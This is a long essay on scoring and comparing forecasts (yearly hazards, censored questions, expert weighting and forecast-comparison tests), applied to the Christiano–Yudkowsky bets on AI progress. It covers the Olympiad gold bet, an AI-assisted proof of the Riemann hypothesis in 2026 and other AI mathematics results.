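Suppose the logarithm of some measure rises by 0.5 a year on average and must rise by another 3 to reach a milestone, so the trend line gets there in six years. If yearly growth typically varies by 0.25 and the record contains 20 past changes, Farmer and Lafond's formula for the errors of trend forecasts gives a chance of about 3% of being there after four years. With only five past changes, the chance is 7%, and if yearly growth also varies by 0.5 instead of 0.25, it is 23%. A forecaster can therefore reasonably say "not within four years" from a long, steady record but not from a short, erratic one.

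The trend forecaster should also not say 2% every year. With the long record, the hazard is roughly 0.06% in year three, 3% in year four, 18% in year five and 37% in year six. Someone who expects jumps would give a flatter series, because a jump could come in any year. The trend forecaster finishes 2.1 bits ahead of someone who said 15% every year if the event arrives in year six, but about 7 bits behind if it arrives in year three. A sceptic who still says 2% in year five is not following this trend, even if they claim to be, which is a fair version of Yudkowsky's complaint.

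### Changing a forecast

Forecasters should change their hazards as they learn more, and a judge can score whatever hazard they gave at the start of each year. Suppose the event comes in year ten. One sceptic says 2% every year. Another says 2% for seven years, then sees signs that the event may be near and says 10%, 25% and 50% for the next three. The second sceptic finishes 4.1 bits ahead. If the signs had been misleading and nothing had happened in those three years, the second would have finished 1.5 bits behind.

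However, this only tests forecasts for the year ahead. At the start of year seven, both sceptics thought there was about an 8% chance that the event would come within four years, so the second's forecast was no more useful to anyone who needed four years' warning. To measure lead time, a judge can ask for a one-year and a four-year forecast every year and keep a separate record for each. Yudkowsky suggested something similar when he asked if he could put his four-year question to Christiano again at the end of 2022 and every year after. The four-year forecasts overlap, so one event can decide four of them at once, and the judge should not treat them as independent.

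Metaculus lets people change their forecasts at any time and averages their scores over time. Its *New scoring system* (2016) introduced this to reward people for forecasting early and being right for as long as possible, rather than "sneaking in with a prediction at the end". The drawback is that a last-minute forecast hardly counts, even if it contains important news. The *Scores FAQ* gives the example of someone who makes no forecast on the first day of a five-day question, then forecasts 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The event happens, and the daily baseline scores of 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68 average 27.

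Time-averaging rewards misreporting if an event ends the question early and the judge averages only over the time it was open. Suppose a two-year question asks whether something will happen, and the true hazard is 15% a year. The chance of a yes is 1 − 0.85² = 28%. If the event comes at the end of the first year, the first year's score is the whole average. Otherwise it is only half. An early yes therefore counts double, and the forecaster's best report in the first year is 37%. Metaculus prevents this by dividing by the question's planned length and counting the time after an early ending as zero. Each day then has the same weight whatever happens, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true 28%.

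This corrects the size of the score but not when the forecaster receives it. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, point out that a forecaster who gives a high probability to an early event may get a good score soon, while one who gives it a low probability has to wait until the deadline. Impatient forecasters therefore have a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early event. If they value points received early *w* times as much as points received at the deadline, they do best by reporting *w* times the true odds.

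Hoga and Lehmann looked for this in Metaculus data. They compared 775 questions that resolved on a scheduled date with 798 that could resolve early only if the event happened. When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the scheduled questions and only 17.1% of the time on the others. The gap remained when they balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters' answers on the two kinds of question. But turning 17.1% into 25% requires a *w* of about 1.6, which would mean forecasters were very impatient for reputation points. Some of the gap may have another cause, such as people being slow to lower their forecasts as time runs out. Yearly hazard scores avoid most of the problem, because the judge can publish every score at the end of the year, whether or not the event happened.

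### Questions that are still open

A judge who scores only resolved questions makes almost the same mistake as one who scores only the jumps. Suppose 100 technologies each have a 2% chance a year of reaching some milestone. After five years, about ten have reached it, and on those ten the 15% forecaster leads by a total of 25 bits. But the other 90 have each had five quiet years, on which the 2% forecaster leads by a total of 92 bits. The 2% forecaster is therefore about 67 bits ahead overall, though a judge who scored only the resolved questions would rank the 15% forecaster first.

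Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Until every deadline had passed, the forecasts looked too low, because the resolved questions included events that had happened early but not those that would fail to happen by their deadlines. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, of which only 35 had a deadline after the data were collected. Including those 35 made events seem 1.47 percentage points more frequent, given the forecasts.

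Forecasts about AI have the same problem. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that six of the seven date questions that had resolved did so earlier than the community expected, five of them before the date by which the community had given them only a 25% chance of resolving. On their own, these results are not strong evidence that AI was moving faster than people thought, because the seven came from a set of 41 date questions, most with distant expected dates, and the first to resolve were naturally the early ones. The post therefore also checked how many of all 41 the community would have expected to resolve by then.

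One remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known. This is fair but wasteful. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years, and under this rule nobody could score them until 2038. Lehmann prefers to collect a probability for each year, so that a judge can score the years that have already passed.

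The log score handles open questions easily. If the event has not happened after ten years, each forecaster gets the logarithm of the probability they gave to its happening later or never. That probability is 0.98¹⁰ = 82% for the 2% forecaster and 0.85¹⁰ = 20% for the 15% forecaster, a difference of 2.05 bits, or 0.205 bits per year. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) explain why this is proper in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*. The judge first converts the forecast into probabilities for the outcomes observable by now, which here are the event in year 1, in year 2 and so on up to year 10, or "not yet", and then applies an ordinary proper rule to those eleven outcomes.

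The method gives the same score to two people who agree about the first ten years but disagree about later ones. It also assumes that the reason for stopping after ten years has nothing to do with when the event will happen. If a judge stops scoring because a laboratory has hinted at a breakthrough next month, "not yet" is misleading.

*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the log score remains proper when some cases are still open, but commonly used versions of the Brier score and CRPS do not. Jonkers and colleagues give corrected versions. A simple alternative is to apply the Brier score to each year's hazard, and *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes a family of proper scores that apply directly to hazards. With yearly Brier scores, the 2% and 15% forecasters tie if the event comes in about year 12,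 compared with year 15 under the log score.

### Moving trust from one forecaster to another

An onlooker who has to act before the dispute is settled can split their trust between the forecasters and adjust the split as results come in. They multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to add up to one. Starting with half on each, they would put 67% on the 2% forecaster after five quiet years. If the event came in year six, that weight would fall to 21%.

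This is equivalent to giving the forecasters a fixed amount of money and letting them bet against each other. Suppose each has $50 and divides it between the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they forecast. The 2% forecaster puts $49 on a quiet year and $1 on the event, and the 15% forecaster puts $42.50 on a quiet year and $7.50 on the event. They then split the $100 in proportion to their stakes on the outcome that happened. After a quiet year they have $53.55 and $46.45, and after the event they would have $11.76 and $88.24. Their shares of the money always equal the onlooker's weights, so a forecaster who has lost nearly everything has little influence on the next year's combined forecast.

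The combined forecast is the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities, which is 8.5% for the event in the first year. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) states that, in general, such an average never finishes more than −log₂(w) bits behind the best forecaster, where w is that forecaster's starting weight. With two forecasters who start with equal weights, the gap is at most one bit, however long they continue.

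The guarantee helps much less if the best forecaster changes. Van Erven and colleagues illustrate this with two crude models that predict each character in *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, one from the previous character and the other from the previous two. The simpler model has less to learn, and over the first 100,000 characters it builds up a lead of about 40,000 bits. After that the other model predicts better, but the weighted average keeps following the simpler one for about another 210,000 characters, until the totals are level, because it favors the model with the better long-run record.

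This could easily happen in the dispute about jumps. Forecaster A gives a measure a 5% chance of jumping each year, and forecaster B gives it 20%. After 20 quiet years, A leads by 5 bits, and an onlooker who began with equal weights gives B a weight of only 3%. If the field then enters a period with frequent jumps, B's weight rises above 50% only after three jumps in a row.

In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) developed a method for this problem that became known as "fixed share". After the usual multiplication, each forecaster gives a small, fixed share of their weight to the others. This keeps every weight from falling close to zero, so a forecaster who was wrong for a long time can recover quickly. Herbster and Warmuth proved a limit on how much more the method can lose than following the best forecaster in each period, chosen in hindsight. The limit rises with the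 number of switches between forecasters, but only with the logarithm of the record's length. For scores with a limited range, they also developed a variant whose limit doesn't depend on that length.

| Method | Weight on B after 20 quiet years | Weight on B after a jump in year 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by the probabilities | 3% | 11% |
| Fixed share of 1% | 8% | 27% |
| Fixed share of 5% | 24% | 55% |

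The jump provides the same 2 bits of evidence in every row. The methods differ because using a 5% share means assuming that the better forecaster changes about once every 20 years, while using a 1% share means assuming about once a century. Someone who chose the share after the jump could get almost any answer.

A larger share is useful only if jumps come in clusters. Compared with ordinary weights, the 5% share gains about 1 bit if there is another jump in year 22 and loses 0.1 bits if there isn't. If the jump was isolated, the method has moved trust to B just as A's forecasts become the better ones again. No method of switching can help if nobody knows in advance which forecaster will do better each year. When jumps are independent and equally likely every year, an onlooker should estimate how common they are.

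Van Erven and colleagues' own solution is the "switch distribution". It gives a starting weight to each possible plan, such as "follow A throughout" or "follow A for 20 years and then B", and updates the weights by how well each plan would have forecast. Suppose the first plan starts with a weight of 50% and the second with 1%. Their forecasts are identical for 20 years, so the odds against the second plan stay at 50 to 1. One jump then reduces the odds to 12.5 to 1, and a second in a row would reduce them to about 3 to 1. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) shows that this method generalises fixed share by letting the chance of a switch decline over time, so that the extra loss stays bounded if there are only a few switches. A declining chance is a little awkward for a dispute about technology, since it makes a change in the better forecaster less likely the longer the record gets.

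### What a test can conclude after one jump

The usual way to test whether one forecaster is really more accurate than another is the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between their scores by an estimate of its random error. A result beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In each of the first 20 years, all quiet, A scores exactly 0.248 bits better than B. Because the difference never varies, the estimated error is zero and the test statistic is undefined. After a jump in year 21, a simple version of the test gives 1.35 in A's favour, which is not significant.

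*Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2010) proposed two tests for cases where the better forecaster may change. The "fluctuation test" calculates the average difference between the forecasters' scores over a moving window and checks whether it is ever further from zero than chance would explain. The "one-time reversal test" looks for a single date at which the better forecaster changed. With a five-year window, A leads by 0.248 bits a year until the jump, and B then leads by 0.20 bits a year in every window that includes the jump. But the paper's simulations showed that short windows produce too many false alarms, while long ones dilute a brief change in relative performance.

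*Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) proved that both kinds of test can fail completely when the difference lies in a single period. Suppose one forecaster does better by a large amount *D* in one of *T* periods, and the two tie in the rest. The average difference is *D*/*T*, but the outlier also raises the estimated random error of that average to about *D*/*T*. Their ratio is therefore about 1 however large *D* is, and a larger shock makes the test more certain to find no difference.

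Iacone and colleagues found this in forecasts of American economic output. Without the Covid-19 period, the tests showed that professional forecasters' estimates for the current quarter were more accurate than assuming no growth. With the pandemic quarters included, the tests no longer showed this. For a shock whose date is known, they recommend a test that compares the difference in accuracy during that period with the spread of differences in ordinary periods. It can show that the shock changed the forecasters' relative performance, but not which of them will do better in future. They also advise leaving such short episodes out of the main comparison. That makes sense for someone who wants to forecast ordinary quarters, but in the dispute over jumps it would remove the years that the two sides disagree about most.

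*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops a test that works even on a single outcome. It uses an "e-value", which is the payoff from a one-dollar bet against some hypothesis. The bet's expected payoff must be at most a dollar if the hypothesis is true, so a large payoff is evidence against the hypothesis. Turning $1 into $20 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The bettor can reinvest each payoff in the next bet, so e-values from successive years multiply.

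The size of the payoff depends on the hypothesis. The table shows what B's supporters could win by betting that B's 20% is right.

| Hypothesis | Payoff after a jump | Payoff after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| The true chance is no more than A's 5% | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| A has the better expected log score | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| A has the better expected Brier score | 1.6 | 0.91 |

The first payoff is the likelihood ratio. The others are smaller because A doesn't have to be exactly right to be the better forecaster. If the true chance is 8%, A's 5% is too low but still has a better expected score than B's 20%. B has the better expected log score only if the true chance is above 11%, and the better expected Brier score only if it is above 12.5%. Even under the first hypothesis, one jump leaves the bettor well short of 20, and reaching it would take three jumps in a row. If the bettor had started 20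 quiet years earlier, a dollar would have shrunk to three cents before the jump and recovered to only 13 cents afterwards.

E-values let people look at the results and stop whenever they like. In one of Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, common tests that should have given a false alarm 5% of the time did so up to 15% of the time when the user could stop early. However, e-values need more data than a test with a fixed number of forecasts. They also test the strong hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other in every period. Rejecting it shows only that the other was better at some point. Someone who expects A to be better on trend and B to be better at breaks already believes that.

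The test becomes more informative if the judge restricts it to periods that meet some condition, which Henzi and Ziegel allow as long as the condition is known when the forecasts are made. The judge may ask whether B does better in fields that both sides had already called uncrowded, or in the year after a jump, but may not pick out the years that turned out to have jumps.

Choe and Ramdas test the weaker and usually more interesting hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on average over the whole period. Their main method requires scores with a limited range, so it works with the Brier score but not with the ordinary log score. After 20 quiet years and one jump, A's Brier score is better than B's by an average of 0.023. Even a simple 95% interval that is valid only at that date would extend about 0.09 on either side of that average, and an interval of the same type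 that stays valid at every date would be wider. Choe and Ramdas also compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds were better on average, but the interval did not consistently exclude zero until after about 10,000 games.

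## What could the two sides bet on, and how did it turn out?

Two forecasters can only be compared on questions where they give different numbers, and Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding any. For almost any question that would be settled within a few years, both would extend the current trend. They might therefore agree every year until the last jump, which Yudkowsky thought nobody would survive, so a bet on it could never be settled. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky spent much of a long conversation in 2021 trying to solve this problem.

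### The search for a disagreement

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, proposed betting on a set of N benchmarks. Language models' scores tend to improve predictably as developers make the models bigger. Yudkowsky could bet that scores on more than K of the N benchmarks would break above their trends within two or three years, and Christiano could bet against it.

A basket turns a small disagreement about each benchmark into a large one about the total. Suppose there are 20 independent benchmarks, and Christiano gives each a 5% chance of breaking upwards while Yudkowsky gives each 15%. Christiano should then give a 7.5% chance to more than two breaks, and Yudkowsky should give 60%. Yudkowsky would gain 3 bits if it happened, and Christiano would gain 1.2 bits if it didn't. (Real benchmarks share causes, so both would have to allow for many breaking together.)

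Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted that they would give different numbers. Each thought his view fit the present, so each would estimate the chance of a trend breaking by checking how often similar trends had broken before. Yudkowsky imagined pointing to a trend, such as the shrinking time AI takes to go from matching humans to far surpassing them, and Christiano replying that he would follow that trend too. Yudkowsky also expected benchmark scores to stay on trend because researchers aim at them, even if the scores stopped reflecting real ability.

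Christiano replied that it was fine if they agreed about all the near-term evidence and differed only about the end. But in that case, he said, the evidence favored neither side, so Yudkowsky could not also say that experience had discredited gradualist thinking.

Yudkowsky suggested showing forecasters a measure's values for only two years, say 2010 and 2011, and asking them to forecast the rest. Their answers would depend on how often they expect trends to break in general, which is what they disagree about. He acknowledged that it is hard to find forecasters who don't already know the field. An organiser could perhaps use obscure historical series with the names removed.

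Cotra also suggested looking for questions about machine learning on which Christiano disagreed with superforecasters and Yudkowsky deferred to them. Yudkowsky said Christiano could earn credit from him by beating the superforecasters. But he would not promise to take their side every time, because they had been wrong about AlphaGo and Christiano knew the field. Christiano was willing to bet, but thought it would be more useful to discuss the main arguments, or what each of them expected over the next five years.

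Yudkowsky preferred to work backwards from their different endings. He said that if fairly good programmers came to earn $20 million a year, the world would look more like Christiano's. Christiano's signs of Yudkowsky's world included AI that could fully replace programmers while total investment in improving it stayed small, and a DeepMind demonstration that created ten times as much value as the company's research had cost. These examples clarify the two views, but nobody can score them without dates and probabilities.

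Rob Bensinger of MIRI later described a test with 50 tasks that might suit Yudkowsky better. Yudkowsky would expect everyone to be fairly bad at predicting AI's performance on the tasks over the next five years, and he would expect more sudden jumps than Christiano would. To make this a bet, both sides would have to say how badly people would do. Suppose that for each task, experts give a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the result, and Yudkowsky says each range has a 40% chance of missing. If 20 ranges miss, he gains 7.5 bits on the experts, and if only ten miss, he loses 6.6. Dependence between the tasks would reduce both figures, but a test like this could still provide far more evidence than any bet the two men made.

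Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, complained that Yudkowsky's view either led to no near-term predictions that differed from the obvious ones, or led only to general predictions that were hard to bet on. He gave Yudkowsky no credit for the hours spent trying to find a bet. A defender answered that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. People could have used physics to predict that a probe would reach the Moon one day, but not when, or what rockets would be like in five years. The defender also said that Yudkowsky had offered to bet against any sufficiently ambitious list of Christiano's predictions. Turner said he would think more highly of a formal proposal that scored both men.

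The Moon example shows how someone could be right about the eventual outcome without being able to forecast the next few years. But such a person has no forecasting record, so Turner is right about the credit, though his criticism does not show that Yudkowsky's view is false.

### The Olympiad bet

The one clear disagreement they found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants get four and a half hours to solve three problems. About the top 8% win gold medals, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win gold by the end of 2025.

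Christiano at first thought a gold medal by 2025 was completely out of reach, and at one point he put the probability below 4%. He then looked up past problems and the scores needed for medals, and raised it to 8%. He gave a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published the terms that February. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before one of those contests could get gold in it under the usual time limits. Christiano invited him to state a higher probability in advance if he wanted more credit for a win. After emailing him, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%. The stakes were therefore

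gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky;

no gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits, or about 1/8 of a bit, for Christiano.

This bet could provide only a little evidence about such a large dispute. If the true chance was 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits on average. If it was 8%, Christiano could expect to gain 0.04 bits. It would take roughly 70 to 80 independent bets of this kind to reach odds of 10 to 1 for one side. Christiano said he would have liked a bigger batch of bets, and that they had also looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely but had found no clean disagreement.

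He also said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended less on a slow, smooth increase in scale than he had thought. That change implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Given his overall 8% probability of a gold, he must have thought a gold had about a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and a 6% chance if it wasn't. To be consistent, he should have lowered the 30% to about 28% if there was no gold.

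Even so, he thought the bet had little to do with the main arguments, because there was practically no trend to extrapolate, few people had worked on automated theorem proving, and not much money depended on it. The gradualist view is about crowded and valuable fields, so it implied little about this one.

After Yudkowsky won, Christiano first wrote that someone who had given the two men equal weight should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter thought this far too strong, and proposed a factor of 1.05 if Yudkowsky won and 1.005 if Christiano did. Those factors would be about right if the two general views had implied chances of 10.5% and 10%, instead of 16% and 8%. Christiano largely agreed and moved the claim to a footnote. Each man had thought about the question for only a few hours, so the bet tested their quick guesses better than their views of the world.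 The commenter may also have given the bet less weight because people already had other evidence about both men.

### What happened in 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with their time limits and no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that both systems scored 35 out of 42. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) adds that Google cooperated with the organisers while OpenAI acted alone. It also reports that prediction-market prices had implied a gold that year was unlikely.

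Before the contest, Christiano commented on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market about the bet, to explain how he would judge the result. The system had to exist before 15 July 2025, finish each day's problems within four and a half hours, and solve enough of them, with no partial credit. It could try many proofs but had to choose one itself, and a company could not run a hundred systems and report only the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. After the results, he confirmed that Yudkowsky had won, and Manifold closed the question on 9 December.

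Yudkowsky's lead is one bit only for the version of the question that Christiano chose. Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano thought he would have given 10% if AI companies had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until the end of that year, which would have reduced the lead to 0.7 bits. His early forecast of 4% would have increased it to 2 bits. He pointed out that he had revised the 4% within a week because of what he had learned about the Olympiad, not because he had seen any progress in AI. But he admitted that progress in mathematics since then had been close to the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

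The 4% forecast about the hardest problem turned out better for Christiano, but only because he had defined "hardest" in advance. It normally meant problem 6, but it meant problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which only five contestants did. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the systems failed to solve it. They also took up to three days on some problems. In 2025 problem 6 counted as the hardest, and neither company's system solved it. Yudkowsky had given no probability for this forecast, but if he had said 8%, Christiano would have gained 0.06 bits.

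Christiano was also partly right about what AI would find difficult. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems, and the problem that both systems failed to solve in 2025 was one of these. But he expected that any gold would probably come from a more traditional theorem prover, in a year when four correct answers were enough. Instead, language models won gold in a year that required five.

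The gold medal earned Yudkowsky a bit, but it was not clearly a jump. DeepMind's systems had solved four of the six problems in 2024 and finished one point short of gold, though with much more time. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 result was mainly a gain in reliability. The five problems that AI solved were easy to medium by Olympiad standards, and the sixth was one of only three since 2000 that the Olympiad coach Evan Chen rated "brutal". The contest therefore placed AI's ability only within the wide range between medium and brutal. A forecaster who expects faster progress can win a bet like this even if they are wrong that progress is jumpy.

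### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In 2021 Yudkowsky mentioned an automated proof of it as something that could happen before AI had much effect on the economy. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that this would happen before the world economy had sustained growth of 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky's probability was above 90%, which would have made this question much more informative than the one about the Olympiad. Yudkowsky did not accept that number.

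On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Understanding AI (2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent groups confirmed the next day that the proof was correct. Alessandro Maria Masullo's rival draft, written without AI, was about 900 pages long and unfinished. World output was still growing by only about 3% a year, so the proof came well before any faster growth.

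Few forecasters had expected this. The Metaculus estimate was about 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July (Mowshowitz, 2026). Some people on the site leave old forecasts unchanged, so the best-informed estimate was probably for an earlier date. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes this one, by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only 35 days before the announcement. When AI won gold at the Olympiad in 2025, Willison (2025) quoted another mathematician, Daniel Litt, as saying that an AI proof was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon.

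Forecasters had some warning. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a step towards the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime, but he found the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Tao's remark and the last Metaculus estimate both came after the October result, so the forecasters knew about it and still expected a long wait.

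A few people expected the proof. Matt Schwartz won $200 by betting in December 2024 that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. A story posted in July 2026 dated the proof to 21 November 2026, which was off by one day. But the same story also had AI overturning Gödel's theorem on the limits of proof in February 2027, so its author probably deserves little credit for the date.

### Was the proof automated?

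Christiano asked about an "automated proof" and Yudkowsky about a "machine-proven" hypothesis, but neither defined his term. By Alpöge's account, he set the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler problem and guided Claude to the setting where they might work. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied ideas that astonished him. It also helped him put the argument into Lean. Hindustan Times called the result a collaboration between human and machine.

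The proof probably counts as "automated" if that means the machine did most of the difficult work, but not if it means the machine received only the problem. Under the stricter definition, Christiano's question is technically still open, but it would be hard to settle because an AI that produced a proof now could have learned from Alpöge's. The two men could have avoided this ambiguity by agreeing beforehand how much help a mathematician could give.

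Even if the proof counts, we don't know Yudkowsky's number. He said loosely that he might give 65% to a proof before the end of the world if the end was a long way off, and 40% if it was within about five years. He said his disagreement with Christiano was mostly about the growth, which he did not expect to see before the end, rather than the proof. He wanted someone to estimate when growth might reach 7% without much help from AI before he would bet even at 80%.

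Suppose he gave a 50% chance to the proof coming first, 5% to the growth coming first, and 45% to the world ending before either. Then his answer to Christiano's question, taken literally, was 50%. But if they would have called off the bet when neither event happened, his answer was 0.50 / 0.55 = 91%, close to Christiano's guess. His lead over Christiano's one in three is 0.6 bits at 50% and 1.4 bits at 91%.

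A proof that comes before the growth must also come before the end of the world, so Yudkowsky's probability for it could not exceed the 40–65% he gave to a proof before the end. His lead on the literal question is therefore at most log₂(0.65 / 0.33) ≈ 1 bit, and Christiano would be ahead if Yudkowsky's probability was below Christiano's 33%. The outcome seems to favour Yudkowsky, but an exact score would imply more precision than we have.

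After the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the canary in the coal mine for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the news to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. In 2021 he had been more cautious and did not insist on this bet, because the hypothesis might turn out to be an unfairly easy target for existing methods while great gaps still separated those methods from general intelligence. Christiano had also said that an automated proof would not surprise him much, because nobody knew how difficult formal mathematics was compared with other things AI might do. Going by what both men said then, the proof is weaker evidence about how AI will end up than Yudkowsky's reaction suggests.

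### A wave of solved problems

The Riemann proof came at the end of six months of major results in mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem. On 6 October it released hundreds of results.

Hindustan Times reports that people used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems between September and the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the October release alone included 90 of the top 500 open problems on one ranking.

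Whether this counts as a jump depends on how fast people had been solving the same 500 problems before. At five a year, 90 solutions would be 18 years of progress, a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard. At 20 a year, they would be four and a half years, too little to count.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had forecast a count of solved problems. Such a count also has the same weakness as pass/fail marking, because an AI that gets steadily better at mathematics will solve almost no famous problems for years, and then perhaps many in quick succession once it is good enough.

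Part of the increase may have come from people asking AI the right questions. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release, mostly with a single standard prompt. The solutions took about three hours of computing each on average. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the model solved 372 problems and that the company did not say which ones it had failed to solve. In August a model called Astra had solved ten major problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that two models that were already available later solved at least one of them when people asked. So some of the ability existed before it appeared in the count. OpenAI also released weeks of work on one day, which makes any daily or monthly record look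 more abrupt.

Lists of open problems can mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of Erdős's problems changed from "open" to "solved" on one website between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years before the site was updated. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR judged that mathematical discovery had probably sped up but was hard to measure. It had found three problems from older published lists that people had fully or partly solved with AI that year. Those lists predate the wave of AI solutions, so nobody could have chosen their problems to make it look impressive.

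I think the wave is moderately awkward for the gradualist view. If we define a field by its task, as Christiano does, the most famous problems in mathematics were a crowded field, because generations of mathematicians had tried to solve them. A gradualist could reply that there is little money in them, or that AI's underlying ability improved smoothly. Christiano predicted this kind of argument in 2021. He expected Yudkowsky to point to impressive new applications that nobody had been tracking. He expected to reply that they weren't very valuable, and that the result was on trend if one traced the trend backwards. Yudkowsky would then object that nobody had been measuring it at the time.

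### The forecasts that nobody opposed

Christiano also made forecasts about self-driving cars in November 2021, when he and Yudkowsky discussed what AI would be like in 2024. He gave a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving and, if it didn't, a 10% chance that its rival Waymo would have expanded to about half of the big American cities. At the end of 2024, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" product still needed a driver to supervise it, and Waymo offered driverless taxis to the public in only a few cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

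Christiano had therefore given a probability of 2/3 × 0.9 = 60% to what happened. Someone who said 50% to each question would have given it 25% and finished 1.3 bits behind him. Yudkowsky asked the questions but gave no probabilities, so Christiano gained nothing on him. If Yudkowsky had said 50% for Tesla and 20% for Waymo, Christiano would have gained 0.6 bits, more than half of what he lost on the Olympiad.

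Christiano's median prediction for translation was that by 2024 people would be able to converse through a machine about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He also expected voice translation, with longer delays and higher costs. He thought the method would be boring, probably a big language model with some extra training. These predictions were roughly right for the major languages. He was less accurate about the business. He expected Google to have a fairly large lead and translation to cost about a cent a word, but by 2024 several companies' chatbots could do it for far less. Yudkowsky also thought good machine translation was within reach, so they may not have disagreed much.

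They came closer to a real disagreement about sudden gains in efficiency. Christiano had noticed that the paper introducing transformers, the design behind modern language models, seemed to report a gain on translation equivalent to using 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He admitted that this counted against his view, but he expected such gains to shrink as the field grew, while Yudkowsky expected more of them. Christiano said that if DeepMind beat Google Brain, another Google laboratory, by a factor of ten on translation in the following year, that would count significantly against his view. DeepMind announced nothing of the kind in 2022. Christiano should get a little credit for this, but neither he nor Yudkowsky gave a probability.

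The table includes the "Bayes point" that Yudkowsky conceded over EfficientZero, the game-playing program.

| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome | Evidence between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | Yes | 1 bit for Yudkowsky |
| Hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 | 4% | No number | No | None that anyone can score |
| Automated Riemann proof before 7% growth | 1/3 | No firm number | Proved, with a mathematician's guidance | Probably favours Yudkowsky, by up to about 1.4 bits |
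| EfficientZero a large break from trend | No number in advance | No number in advance | Mostly no | An unmeasured point for Christiano |
| Tesla self-driving in 2024 | 1/3 | No number | No | None that anyone can score |
| Waymo in half of big cities in 2024, if not Tesla | 10% | No number | No | None that anyone can score |
| Real-time translation in 2024 | Described a median | No number | Roughly as described | None that anyone can score |
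| Tenfold gain by DeepMind on translation in 2022 | Would be surprised | Less surprised | No | Slightly favours Christiano |

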